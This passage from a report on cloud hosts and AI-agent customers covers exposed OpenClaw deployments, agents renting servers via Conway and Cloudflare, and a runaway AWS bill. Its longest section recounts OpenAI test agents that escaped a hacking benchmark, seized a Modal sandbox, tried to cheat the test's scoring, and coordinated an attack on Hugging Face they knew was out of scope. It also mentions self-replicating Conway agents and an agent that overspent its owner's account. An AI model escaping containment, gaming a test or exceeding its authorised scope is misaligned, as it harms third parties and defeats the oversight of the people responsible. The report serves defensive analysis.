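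The host decides whether to make that link in a one-click product that uses containers, but on a bare VPS the customer decides, often by copying a command from a tutorial. Docker handles traffic to linked ports separately from the server's ordinary firewall, so a customer who blocks port 18789 in that firewall can easily leave it open by mistake.

Some owners also have a reason to keep the server reachable. Kunpeng, Huawei's server platform, warns that closing public access cuts the agent off from WhatsApp, WeChat and other chat services that deliver messages by contacting the server, so an owner who follows the security advice may find that the agent stops answering. Other instructions give up some protection for convenience. A quick-start guide from the sandbox service E2B keeps the token but switches off the approval of new devices, using a setting that OpenClaw has since disabled.

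A flaw known as ClawBleed let an attacker steal an agent's token by getting its owner to click a link the attacker had created. According to Techzine, this worked even on agents that accepted only local connections. InfoQ (2026) reports that the flaw affected every version before 2026.1.29, so owners had to update to be protected.

### What an agent customer is worth to a host

Hosts had commercial reasons to make installation easy. OpenClaw is free and anyone can offer it, so they could compete only on price, convenience and whatever protection they added. Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Offer Free OpenClaw Installations to Boost Cloud Services* (2026) describes how Tencent and ByteDance gave away installation help to win cloud customers. In early March, nearly a thousand people queued outside Tencent's Shenzhen headquarters to have its engineers install the software, according to Sun (2026),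 *China's OpenClaw Craze Amid Tencent's Launch of Related Products*.

Agents are also attractive business for hosts because they run continuously. A developer may rent a server for a weekend, but an agent that checks email every half hour needs one all year. Some hosts also sell access to the AI model that the agent uses. AWS News Feed (2026) lists Amazon's model service as the default for OpenClaw on Lightsail, and DigitalOcean describes its one-click product as an "on-ramp" to its paid model services. The Asset reports that model fees can reach hundreds of dollars a day for complicated work. A host that charges for model use earns more as the agent does more, even if the agent is guessing passwords, so it could not easily use the flat-fee argument that helped Cox.

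The harm from a compromised agent falls mostly on people other than the host. Fortune (2026) reports that attackers have tricked OpenClaw agents into uploading financial data and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, a loss the owner bears. If an intruder uses the agent to attack a shop, the shop bears the loss. SecurityScorecard's Jeremy Turner predicted in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* that somebody would try to build a botnet from exposed agents. In all three cases the host would keep collecting rent, unless the agents sent enough spam or attack traffic to get its IP addresses onto blocklists.

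A host can spend little time on each of these customers, as a rough calculation shows. If an employee costs $30 an hour and needs 20 minutes to read an abuse report, find the customer, check the evidence and reply, the report costs $10 to handle. The hourly cost and the handling time are assumptions for illustration.

| Plan | Revenue per month | Months of revenue that one report uses up |
|---|---|---|
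| Tencent, promotional price | $0.84 | 11.9 |
| HostGator, two-year term | $3.85 | 2.6 |
| Hostinger | $5.99 | 1.7 |
| DigitalOcean | $12.00 | 0.8 |

The host also has to pay for hardware and electricity out of its revenue. If it kept a fifth of that revenue as profit, one report would cost it more than a year's profit from a HostGator customer.

Cheap hosts can still afford an abuse desk. If one customer in a hundred attracts a report each year, the cost comes to 10 cents per customer, against $46 in annual rent. But they can't profitably have someone study an individual customer's agent to find out whether the owner, an intruder or the model caused the problem. It is much cheaper to forward the report automatically or suspend the server without investigating.

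A host might not want to contact the owners of exposed agents because it would pay for the resulting help-desk calls, while most of the benefit would go to the owners and to strangers. Under the same assumptions, if Alibaba had emailed the owners of its 12,000 exposed instances and they had called as often as the emailed customers in the Mirai trial, the 900 calls would have cost $9,000. If it had restricted the servers and half the owners had called, as in the trial's quarantine group, the 6,000 calls would have cost $60,000, about a tenth of a year's rent on those servers at $4 a month each. Alibaba could afford either amount.

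### Would customers have installed something worse?

The best defence of one-click hosting is that people wanted OpenClaw anyway. DigitalOcean's image is safer for someone who would otherwise have installed it by hand with no authentication token and an open port. Any rented server is probably safer than a laptop with family photographs and saved passwords, because an intruder would find less there. webhosting.today reports that customers had installed most of the instances running without authentication themselves. It also argues that GatorClaw is a real improvement for a small business that would have put OpenClaw on a bare VPS and forgotten about it.

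This argument is convincing for customers who would have installed the agent anyway, but easy installation also attracts people who couldn't have installed it themselves. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned in January that the project was too dangerous for anyone who didn't know how to use a command line, and one-click products are designed for those people. Suppose 1,000 people would install the agent by hand and intruders would take over 6% of their agents, or 60. If a host's image cuts the rate to 2% but 4,000 people buy it, intruders take over 80 agents, so the total rises even though each agent is a third as likely to be hijacked.

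Those numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. The published scans don't separate one-click installations from manual ones. DigitalOcean, Alibaba and Tencent, the first three large hosts to offer OpenClaw, also had the most exposed instances in Hunt.io's sample, but they are popular hosts and would have had many manual installations anyway. The three hosts could settle the question with their own records, since they know which customers started from a ready-made image.

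The argument is also weaker for hosts that install the agent but leave updates to the customer. A customer who chose one-click hosting to avoid technical work is unlikely to read security advisories. For these customers, the argument is stronger for a managed platform that installs the updates.

### What hosts and governments changed

OpenClaw's defaults improved. The software now generates a token during setup and refuses to start with a wider network setting unless the owner has configured authentication. It also rejects blank passwords and the sample ones in its documentation. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, keeps passwords out of the agent's chat history, although TechSpot notes that sandboxing remained off by default. These changes protect new installations and existing ones that are updated, but not servers that their owners have forgotten.

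Hosts also made improvements. Alibaba Cloud lets customers turn off public access to the control page with one click, but they have to know to do it. In August, DigitalOcean's subsidiary Cloudways began selling managed agents that run in isolated environments, and it tests updates before passing them on. *Cloudways Bets That Enterprises Will Pay to Rehabilitate the Agent* (Ellison, 2026) lists prices from a promotional $4.99 to $79.99 a month.

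It is less clear whether hosts told their existing customers about the danger. Hunt.io suggested that hosts search their own networks for exposed agents and write to the owners. None of the large hosts appears to have announced doing this, though they may have done it privately. They could have used the same searches as the researchers, without opening anyone's files or reading their traffic.

At least one small host rewrote its rules for agents. OneClickClaw's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) requires customers to maintain "meaningful human oversight" of their agents, especially when an agent handles money or gives medical or legal advice. Customers are responsible for whatever the agent does, and "The AI did it" is no defence under the policy. The host also invites outsiders to report harmful agent behaviour, a category missing from M3AAWG's ranking of complaints.

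OneClickClaw monitors more than an ordinary VPS host. When a customer turns on direct access to the server, the company records information about those sessions, the network and the file system, including which ports are open. It could use these records to find an exposed control page, but the oversight rule would be much harder to enforce, because the records don't show whether a person read an email before the agent sent it.

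Its penalties escalate from a warning to a rate limit, suspension and finally termination, with the data deleted after 30 days. It can skip the early steps for serious violations. A customer who appeals may wait five business days for an answer, which is a long time for a shop whose agent takes orders.

China's government acted sooner than most, but it restricted users rather than hosts. CyberDesserts reports that on 11 March the authorities barred state-run companies and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices. The restrictions also covered personal phones on company networks, and bank employees had to declare any copies they already had. The Next Web (2026) reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database also published guidelines advising people to use the latest version, limit its exposure to the internet and give it as few permissions as possible.

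Tencent and its rivals could still sell OpenClaw to everyone else. On the day of the restrictions, Tencent Cloud opened a catalogue of more than 13,000 skills that it had copied in bulk from OpenClaw's. Local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that built on the software. When CyberDesserts searched 20 days after the restrictions, half the exposed instances it found were still on the three large Chinese clouds. This is not surprising, since the restrictions were about office devices and most of those servers probably belonged to private developers and start-ups.

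Ordinary users in China lost some enthusiasm for a different reason. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) found that many had given up within a month because setting up an agent took too much time, skill and money. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, later national measures still encouraged the safe use of agents and listed nineteen kinds of application.

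By late 2026, customers could buy much better protection than in January, but the cheapest plans still left most of the upkeep to the customer, the person least likely to do it. After the release of version 2.0, TechSpot wrote that most people had moved on to agents built into apps they already paid for. Companies still had to deal with the copies their employees were running. In November, *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) still warned of major security challenges.

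## Hosts that take AI agents as customers: Conway and Cloudflare

A person still had to buy each one-click product, so the host had a name, a payment card and an email address, even if some were false. In 2026 two services began letting agents do the renting. Conway, which drew attention in February, rents machines to agents that pay in cryptocurrency, without requiring them to identify their owners. Under a design that Cloudflare and the payment company Stripe announced on 30 April, an agent opens an account for a person who has signed in to Stripe.

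### How an agent rents a server from Conway

Conway's creator, Sigil Wen, thinks AI models are already capable enough to act for themselves. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he argues that they are held back by needing a person to sign in, hand over credentials or authorise the payment. Wen therefore built Conway Cloud, which rents out servers, and the Automaton, an open-source agent program that uses them.

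According to Conway Research's *Automaton*, a person starts the program and enters a name, an opening instruction and the address of the agent's creator. The program generates a wallet, the cryptographic keys that control an account on the Ethereum blockchain. The agent signs in to Conway Cloud with these keys and gets an API key. Signing in this way proves that the agent controls the wallet but does not reveal who owns the agent. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* describes the service as having no accounts, identity (KYC) checks or human registration.

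The program comes with Conway's tools for renting Linux servers, using AI models and registering domains, so the agent does not have to search for a host. It pays through a protocol called x402 in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrency tokens meant to keep the value of a dollar. In an x402 payment, according to Cloudflare's developer documentation, the buyer requests something and the seller's server replies with the price, the accepted token and the address to pay. The buyer signs a payment and repeats the request. The seller then checks the payment, settles it on the blockchain and delivers. The buyer needs a wallet but no account or password.

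The agent can spend whatever is in its wallet. As the balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. The setup Conway Research describes has no step in which a person accepts the host's terms. Conway doesn't need a contract to switch off a machine, but without one it might struggle to show that anyone had agreed to pay for damage.

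### What Conway's agents have been seen to do

Conway Research describes agents that earn enough to cover their own costs, rewrite their own code and reproduce. To reproduce, a successful agent is supposed to rent another server, put money in a new wallet, write an opening instruction and start the new agent. The new agent would send part of its earnings back to the agent that created it, according to *Web 4.0, perhaps the narrative most needed by cryptocurrency* (Cookie, 2026).

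There is some evidence that many of these agents ran, but hardly any that they earned money. Wen said in February that thousands of them were checking GitHub, which stores the program's code, for new versions. Wen was also buying server credits $1,000 at a time, and the agents were using them up within minutes. At $5 each, $1,000 pays for 200 servers for a month, so a few thousand people trying out a new program could produce this demand even if no agent made a profit.

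Wen had maxed out several personal credit cards to keep up, so at least some of the agents that were meant to pay for themselves were running on their inventor's credit. Wen was vague about which agents made money, saying that a profitable agent would not advertise its method. That may be true, but it means outsiders cannot check whether any of the agents were profitable.

The other claims are no better supported. According to Cookie, critics complain that the agents' "autonomous evolution" amounts to updating software packages and switching to newer models. The program includes code for creating offspring, but nobody seems to have documented an agent that earned enough to pay for one. Bankless wrote that Conway Cloud had yet to prove it could deliver at meaningful scale.

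Agents like these might waste their users' money or exploit other platforms' payment schemes. Wen responds that building them in public, where other people can watch, is safer than building them in private. This is a reasonable argument for publishing the code, which lets anyone read, for example, the three laws that come with the program. The first law forbids an agent to harm people or break into other systems, even if it would otherwise run out of money.

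But reading the code does not show what thousands of separate agents are doing with it, especially if the successful ones hide their methods. The licence also lets anyone copy the program and delete the laws before starting an agent. Even an unmodified agent is under financial pressure that the laws have to counteract. Conway Research describes an agent that is nearly out of money as "seeking any path to revenue".

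Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected that such agents lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI, so people take longer to find out what has gone wrong. He also doubted that the agents were autonomous, because their models came from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How an agent opens an account at Cloudflare

Cloudflare (2026) announced a design with Stripe that starts with a person who already has a Stripe login. For example, a hairdresser could install Stripe's software, sign in and ask an agent to build a booking page on a new domain.

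1. Discovery. The agent runs a command that lists the services on offer from Cloudflare and other providers, and picks what it needs.
2. Authorisation. Stripe vouches for the hairdresser's identity. If Cloudflare has no account under that email address, it creates one immediately. If it has one, the hairdresser must grant access. The agent then gets an API token that lets it act on the account.
3. Payment. Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, which Cloudflare can use to bill the hairdresser. The agent never sees the card number. If Stripe has no card on file, the agent asks for one.
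4. Spending limit. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider.
5. Terms. The hairdresser must accept Cloudflare's terms of service. If Stripe already has a card on file and the hairdresser is new to Cloudflare, no other step requires a person.

Cloudflare thus has a human customer who has agreed to its rules, but how much it knows about that customer depends on Stripe. The announcement mentions a login, an email address and a payment method, but no passport or company papers. Any other platform with signed-in users can take Stripe's place. If that platform is a start-up that asks its users only for an email address, Cloudflare has little more than that address to identify the customer.

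Little public information seems to exist on how either service has fared since. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains* (2026) reported in May that Stripe Projects, which the system runs through, was in open beta. Neither company appears to have published how many accounts agents have opened or how many of those Cloudflare has suspended. Wen wrote in an undated note on Conway's project page that Conway Cloud had more physical servers and would expand its supply of AI models next.

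### The same abuse report at both hosts

Suppose an agent at each host starts guessing passwords at an online shop, and the shop reports the IP address.

Conway can trace the IP address to a server and the server to a wallet, but it may have no person to contact. The creator's address that the program asks for is presumably another wallet address. A message to the agent may reach only the software that is guessing the passwords.

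Even without finding the owner, Conway can isolate the server, revoke the API key and stop the agent from using any credit it holds there. An agent that buys its model access from Conway loses that access too. If the wallet's keys exist only on the isolated server, the agent also can't reach its money. An ordinary VPS host has none of these extra powers.

If Conway did nothing, the shop could turn to Conway's suppliers, as the people fighting McColo turned to its upstream networks. Conway bought its machines and internet connection from other companies, and Wen's credit card payments would have left a name with some of them. The model companies are also suppliers, so Buterin's second objection is useful here. They could close Conway's account, but every other agent that relied on that account would lose its model too.

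Cloudflare's abuse desk can write to the hairdresser, who probably wants to know that the agent is attacking a shop. If the agent is misusing its access to the account, Cloudflare can also revoke the API token and leave the booking page online. If the attack comes from code that the agent has put on Cloudflare's machines, Cloudflare has to stop that code, and perhaps take down the page too. Stripe could go further and refuse to issue the agent any more payment tokens, which would stop it from buying through Stripe at any provider on the list.

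Both agents could try to rent again elsewhere. A new wallet costs nothing, and other sellers take the same kind of payment. Alby advertises sandboxes billed by the second with no account setup, and ClawHub's *x402 Compute* describes machines that agents can rent with stablecoins. Each agent would have to move its money to the new wallet, and anyone can see such a transfer on a public blockchain. A host could use the transfer to recognise a customer it had banned, but it has little reason to check when a server costs only a few dollars.

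The hairdresser's agent could go back to Stripe's list and choose a different provider, where it would have another $100 to spend. Cloudflare's announcement does not describe any way for a provider to warn Stripe or the other providers about a customer it has suspended. With such a channel, Stripe could apply a suspension across its whole list, and the agent's owner would need a new login and probably a new card to start again. Conway's design has no company that could do this. An identity rule like the one the US government has been drafting since 2021 would be incompatible with Conway's design, at least for foreign customers, while Cloudflare might only need Stripe to check customers' identities more thoroughly.

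### An Amazon bill of $6,531 in one day

An agent can also rent servers through its owner's ordinary cloud account. In May 2026, one did so to scan DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. In *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42*, the network engineer Lan Tian (2026) writes that the agent introduced itself on 9 May as "a friendly AI agent" and asked to join. Its owner wanted an index of the network and had given it a key to an account at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent had to finish before the key expired the following week.

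To make the index, the agent would have to scan the members' machines for open ports. Many members do not mind this if the person scanning announces it first, lets others opt out and keeps to a reasonable speed. The agent planned to scan at 20 gigabits per second, although most of DN42's machines are small VPSs. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent decided to rent five servers with 48 virtual processors each, load balancers to spread traffic among them, and other services. It then submitted the template for this installation repeatedly, and AWS built duplicates.

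The owner noticed about a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. People who discussed the case estimated that a $5-a-month VPS could have done the job.

Logan Kelly, writing for Waxell, which sells controls for agents, points out that the story relies on Lan Tian's account and the owner's messages. For example, the explanation about the repeated template comes from the owner. Nobody outside knows whether the owner had set up a budget alert.

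An alert might have come too late anyway, though other controls act sooner. According to Amazon's documentation, which Kelly quotes, budget information updates up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. The agent was spending $272 an hour on average, so it could have spent between $2,200 and $3,300 between updates.

| Control | When it acts | Likely effect on this bill |
|---|---|---|
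| AWS budget alert | After the billing data updates | Thousands of dollars already spent |
| Alert whenever someone starts a large server | Within minutes | Small loss, if the owner is awake and reacts |
| Rule against large servers, or a quota below 48 processors | When the agent makes the request | AWS refuses the first server |
| Stripe's default cap of $100 per provider | When spending reaches the cap | About 98% lower |
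| Prepaid balance, as at Conway | When the money runs out | No more than the deposit |

AWS customers can set up the first three themselves. AWS also has quotas, but they were evidently too high to stop this agent. Stripe's cap is the only limit in the table that protects customers who pay by card and have never thought about limits. At the average rate, the agent would have reached that cap in 22 minutes, though it would probably have taken somewhat longer because the duplicates accumulated over the day.

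Cloudflare's $100 cap works only if Cloudflare stops the service when a customer reaches it. Cloudflare does not explain in its announcement what happens to an application that is already running at that point. If Cloudflare calculates usage hours later, as AWS does, either Cloudflare or the customer has to pay for the excess. A growing business would eventually have to raise the cap and would then lose some of the protection, since Cloudflare refers customers who raise it to budget alerts.

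Hosts have a financial reason to prevent runaway bills. Most harm from agents falls on strangers, but a runaway bill falls on the host's own customer, who will ask for a refund. In this case, AWS gave up about $4,600 of the bill, though its own cost was probably lower.

Caps also help when someone steals an agent's access. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took the access keys from one of its servers and ran up $14,000 in a day using Anthropic's Claude models on its account. The agency's chatbot needed only one cheap model, but its keys worked for all of them. A thief can resell access to a model straight away, whereas someone who steals access to ordinary servers has to run something profitable on them.

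AWS advises customers to put cost controls outside the agent's control loop, so that nobody can persuade the agent to ignore them. AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes a preview service in which each payment session has a budget and an expiry time. Each budget covers one task, so using it up would not stop everything else on the account.

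None of these limits would do much to stop an agent that guesses passwords. Its owner could rent 24 servers at $4 each, for a total of $96 a month, and attack shops from all of them without reaching the cap.

### What an agent identifier would add

Cloudflare's customer record identifies a person, who may have many agents, while Conway's identifies a wallet. Conway's agents also register under a public standard for agent identity, which lets others verify that they are dealing with the same agent as before but does not give them a person to contact.

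*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes a fuller kind of identifier. Each running instance of an AI system would have its own, and people dealing with the system could look up information attached to it. Two of the problems these IDs are meant to solve are familiar to abuse desks: investigators may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system.

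Suppose the hairdresser runs twenty agents from one server, and one of them attacks the shop. The shop's report contains an IP address that all twenty share. If it also contained an identifier for the agent, the host could tell the hairdresser which one to stop, and the other nineteen could keep taking bookings. If the identifier came with the agent's software version, the host could look for other customers with the same fault. A second host could also check whether an agent had caused trouble at the first, which a new wallet or email address would not reveal.

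*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) proposes tying the identifier to someone a court can hold responsible. It notes that current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly authorised it. Under the proposal, a registry would link each agent to one or more identified people or companies, and software would check the agent's legal authority as it acts. The paper also argues that organisations should admit only registered agents. If hosts did this, an agent whose registration had been withdrawn would find it harder to rent another server.

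A criminal has no reason to show the shop an identifier, so hosts would have to demand one before renting out the server. Even then, the criminal could register a harmless agent and run a different one, and a VPS host that does not inspect its customers' disks would probably not notice. Tying agents to people also fails if an agent can pass the identity check itself with forged or borrowed documents.

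DN42's members banned the agent and made a rule that only real people can take part. The agent had identified itself as an AI in its first message, and the rule will be harder to enforce against agents that don't.

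## July 2026: OpenAI's agents on a Modal customer's sandbox

The agent on DN42 introduced itself as an AI, and its owner soon explained what had happened. By contrast, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shut a large group of AI agents out of its servers on 13 July 2026 but did not learn until 20 July that they were OpenAI's.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym when some of the agents escaped the test environment and reached the internet. Modal, a New York cloud platform for AI developers, hosted a sandbox that a customer had left open to the public. The agents took it over and used it to attack Hugging Face. They never broke into Modal's own systems, but Modal's machines ran their commands for more than four days.

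### Eleven days to find the owner

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | The agents start running commands on the Modal customer's sandbox |
| 11 | They get into Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 | Hugging Face locks them out and contacts Modal |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose agents they were |
| 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data |
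| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to stop its tests |
| 20 | The two companies realise that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that the agents were its own |
| 28 | Reuters names Modal |

Published accounts differ by a few hours on when the agents began running commands on the sandbox. The time was 04:01 UTC on 9 July according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and 08:30 according to OpenAI's technical report. Either way, the agents had the sandbox for about two days before they first got internal data out of Hugging Face, at 04:38 on Saturday, 11 July.

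Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to a timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The actions ran from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, averaging fewer than three a minute. By noze's count, 44% of them fell on 11 July. Most failed, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). The agents still gained administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private code repositories. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seem to relate to hacking tests.

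Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board they had improvised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

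According to OpenAI (2026), the agents used credentials exposed online to enter four accounts, each on a different service. They used one account to relay traffic and prepare attacks, and another to store data. In the other two they only read data. OpenAI did not name the services, but a source told Reuters reporters Seetharaman, Satter and Cai that Modal was one of them. The relay was therefore probably the Modal sandbox. The agents also used free public websites, including text-sharing and screenshot sites, without breaking into any accounts there.

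According to OpenAI's technical report, the storage account belonged to a user of a company the report calls "Organization 1", and the agents kept files there from 9 to 13 July. Some of the files were still public when OpenAI began removing them, about a week after the attack ended. Each of these companies could have interrupted part of the operation, but probably none could have seen all of it.

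Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses AI models to sort security alerts detected it. noze adds that several security tools had raised alerts during the attack, but nobody gave them high enough priority to see that they were connected. The agents had broken in on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

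OpenAI had seen related trouble earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of its internal network, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal server. It made repairs and resumed the tests two days later. It did not yet know about the attack on Hugging Face, which had already alerted the FBI by the time OpenAI called, according to *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said that earlier Reuters reporting on its late discovery contained inaccuracies but did not specify them.

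The companies made the connection almost by accident. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some stolen credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. The name of an OpenAI server also appeared in Hugging Face's evidence. Hugging Face may have had the name before OpenAI's request without recognising it.

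### The customer's open endpoint

According to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, its customer had published an endpoint (an address where a program accepts requests over the internet) that required no authentication and would run code from anyone. The agents' commands ran inside that customer's container and did not reach any other customer. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, gave the same account to Axios in *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

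Hugging Face amended its report to say that the agents had not compromised Modal's infrastructure. OpenAI agrees, though it cites Modal's confirmation. *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, from the law firm Lowenstein, also attributes the exposure to the customer's configuration. Nobody seems to have disputed this publicly.

The customer remains unidentified. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) cites a report that the sandbox was related to CyberGym, an earlier benchmark from the university group behind ExploitGym. Jingxuan He, one of the researchers, did not know who had set up the sandbox but said that whoever did had not secured it properly.

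It is still unclear whether the application had any authentication. Willison, summarising a talk by OpenAI, writes that it had a "weak API key", but Modal and OpenAI's technical report both say that the endpoint required no authentication. Both accounts could be true if the customer added a weak key check to the program but left Modal's own authentication off. This matters for prevention because Modal can presumably look up which customers have its authentication off, but can't easily judge the strength of a key inside a customer's program.

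As far as anyone has reported, the account was lawful and its owner had no part in the attack. A know-your-customer rule would have given Modal the name of a customer who had made a mistake, but would not have led Hugging Face to OpenAI. Modal also seems not to have known about the attack until it was nearly over, so it would have faced little liability even under a rule that holds hosts responsible for what they know.

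### What Modal could have seen

Modal has not published its records of the sandbox, so what it saw of the attack can only be inferred. Most of the signs that a sandbox service normally sees, such as running time and network destinations, were probably ambiguous.

The customer had built the application to run strangers' code, so odd commands from unfamiliar addresses were normal. A few actions a minute would not have strained Modal's network or set off an alarm meant for heavy traffic. The connections to Hugging Face would not have stood out, because AI developers routinely download models and datasets from it. The other websites the agents used had good reputations, so a blocklist would not have helped.

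Clearer signs appeared only on 12 July, when the agents used the sandbox to download a private 731 MB file and, that evening, connected the sandbox to Hugging Face's internal network. A program meant for running short tests had little reason to join another company's private network, but Modal would have had to know the program's purpose to recognize this. By the time of the connection, the agents had been inside Hugging Face for about 42 hours.

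Modal's best chance was probably to notice the open endpoint before anyone misused it, which would not have required reading anyone's traffic. But many customers have good reasons to accept visitors without a login, so a list of open endpoints would include many ordinary websites. Modal would have had to identify the endpoints that ran visitors' code, perhaps by asking customers when they opened one.

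### The first known report to Modal

Wijk and colleagues write that Hugging Face contacted Modal on 13 July to get the agents locked out of the sandbox. No earlier abuse report to Modal is publicly known, and neither company has said how quickly Modal responded.

An abuse desk that waited for complaints would probably have received none for the first two days. The customer apparently had not noticed the agents, and OpenAI did not know they were there. Hugging Face became a victim only on 11 July, and its staff had not yet connected the alerts.

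Some hosts give customers 24 hours to respond to a complaint, which would have been too long in this case. OpenAI says its agents went from running code on one of Hugging Face's machines to having administrator access across several groups of them in less than 13 hours. A host that receives detailed evidence of an attack in progress would do better to isolate the server before writing to the customer.

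The hosting provider should also keep the sandbox's data. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack largely from logs that the agents had left on the sandbox, which it retrieved while stopping them. Sandbox services often delete environments automatically after use, and if Modal had deleted this one immediately, much of that evidence might have been lost. An advisory from Singapore's regulator IMDA similarly called for durable security records and for affected companies, such as Hugging Face and Modal, to coordinate their response.

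Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because the logs were full of attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. An abuse desk that plans to sort complaints with AI could meet the same refusals, so it should first test its model on real attack logs.

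### Which measure might have shortened the attack

After the incident, Modal recommended that customers require authentication on anything they expose to the internet, accept connections only from approved addresses, limit outgoing traffic to what the program needs, and treat visitors' code as untrusted. Modal already offered controls for the first three, but customers had to choose to use them, as with the security updates for OpenClaw.

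Authentication by default would not have prevented this, because Modal says public access is never the default. Someone must have chosen it. Modal could make that choice harder, for example by ending public access after a day unless the customer renews it. That might have closed this endpoint before July, depending on when the customer opened it and whether anyone was still using it.

The agents would probably have looked for another base. They found the credentials for the storage account on 9 July, the same day they took over the sandbox, and in May other OpenAI agents had set up a relay on Hugging Face itself. But finding a replacement might have taken time. Wijk and colleagues report that Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots when they connected from an OpenAI server, so a machine elsewhere was useful to them.

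Limits on outgoing traffic look like the best fit. A service that compiles and tests strangers' code may need no internet access, and without that access the agents could not have used the sandbox to attack anyone else. Modal could apply such a limit by default to any endpoint that runs code without a login. The limit would have to be strict, though. Many AI developers would allow connections to Hugging Face, and that exception would have left the agents the one route they needed. The agents also got around the limits on outgoing traffic in OpenAI's own test environment.

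Isolating the sandbox quickly would have worked at any point, but only if somebody had noticed the agents. If Modal had cut off the sandbox at the end of 10 July, it would have acted before the break-in at Hugging Face and before about 72% of the recorded actions. By 13 July there was less left to prevent. Many of the agents, including important coordinators, had stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably because some process at OpenAI ended them. The rest carried on and copied Hugging Face's source code early on 13 July. Isolating the sandbox even one day sooner might have prevented the copying.

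### When a hostile person runs the agent

OpenAI stopped the tests and shut down the models once it understood what had happened, which a criminal would not do. In two cases reported later in 2026, hostile human operators used machines or accounts that belonged to someone else.

The first, reported in October, was an agent that recruited exposed AI servers. Like Modal's customer, the owner of such a server has a lawful account and an open endpoint. A host that isolates one of these servers protects that owner but leaves the agent's operator with all the others. Hosts would have to act together to stop the whole operation, as in a botnet takedown. Closing the servers beforehand would be easier, since a few large hosts probably have many of them, as with the open Ollama servers.

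In November, Google described the theft of cloud accounts to run AI models. In these cases the host has a better signal than Modal had, because the thief's usage increases the customer's bill, as it did for the small agency that AWS charged $14,000. The host can often revoke the stolen key without interrupting the customer's other services, but it should contact the owner through a channel the thief does not control.

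### The warning of an agent botnet

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of a botnet of AI agents. Sceptics reply that the agents in incidents like this one were following instructions and that their sandboxes were lax. The evidence from July supports one of these claims much better than the other.

The sandboxes were lax. OpenAI left the tests running after the alert in June, and Modal's customer let anyone on the internet run code. OpenAI had also turned off safeguards that it uses in its products, to measure what the models could do at their most capable. It says the standard instructions and software in its products can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure in such a test.

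The claim that the agents were following instructions is weaker. OpenAI had told them to hack, but only a specific target through a specific flaw. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents understood attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside the task, but joined in anyway. The sceptics could answer that the agents also received assignments from each other and may have taken these for instructions, since OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings. But no person had approved those assignments.

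The group resembled a botnet in some ways. Hundreds of agents shared stolen credentials through a message board, and a few of them assigned work to the rest. Schneier compares the incident with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got loose and spread to other people's computers.

But unlike a botnet, which runs on its victims' machines, these agents depended on models that OpenAI ran. OpenAI could therefore stop them all, and did so within days of learning what they were doing. An agent that recruited exposed AI servers could use the models already installed on them, so no model company could switch it off. Apart from the servers' owners, the hosts would be best placed to stop it.

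## Wrongful shutdown and inaction: Railway and the deepfake sites

Modal could have shortened the attack on Hugging Face by isolating its customer's sandbox before asking for an explanation. But a host that acts this quickly will sometimes stop the wrong customer. In May 2026, Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a platform on which other companies run their applications. A host can also fail to stop a customer who is doing harm. In September, researchers traced 88 websites with sexual deepfakes, AI-made images of real people who had not consented, to a handful of large infrastructure companies.

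### Google Cloud suspends Railway

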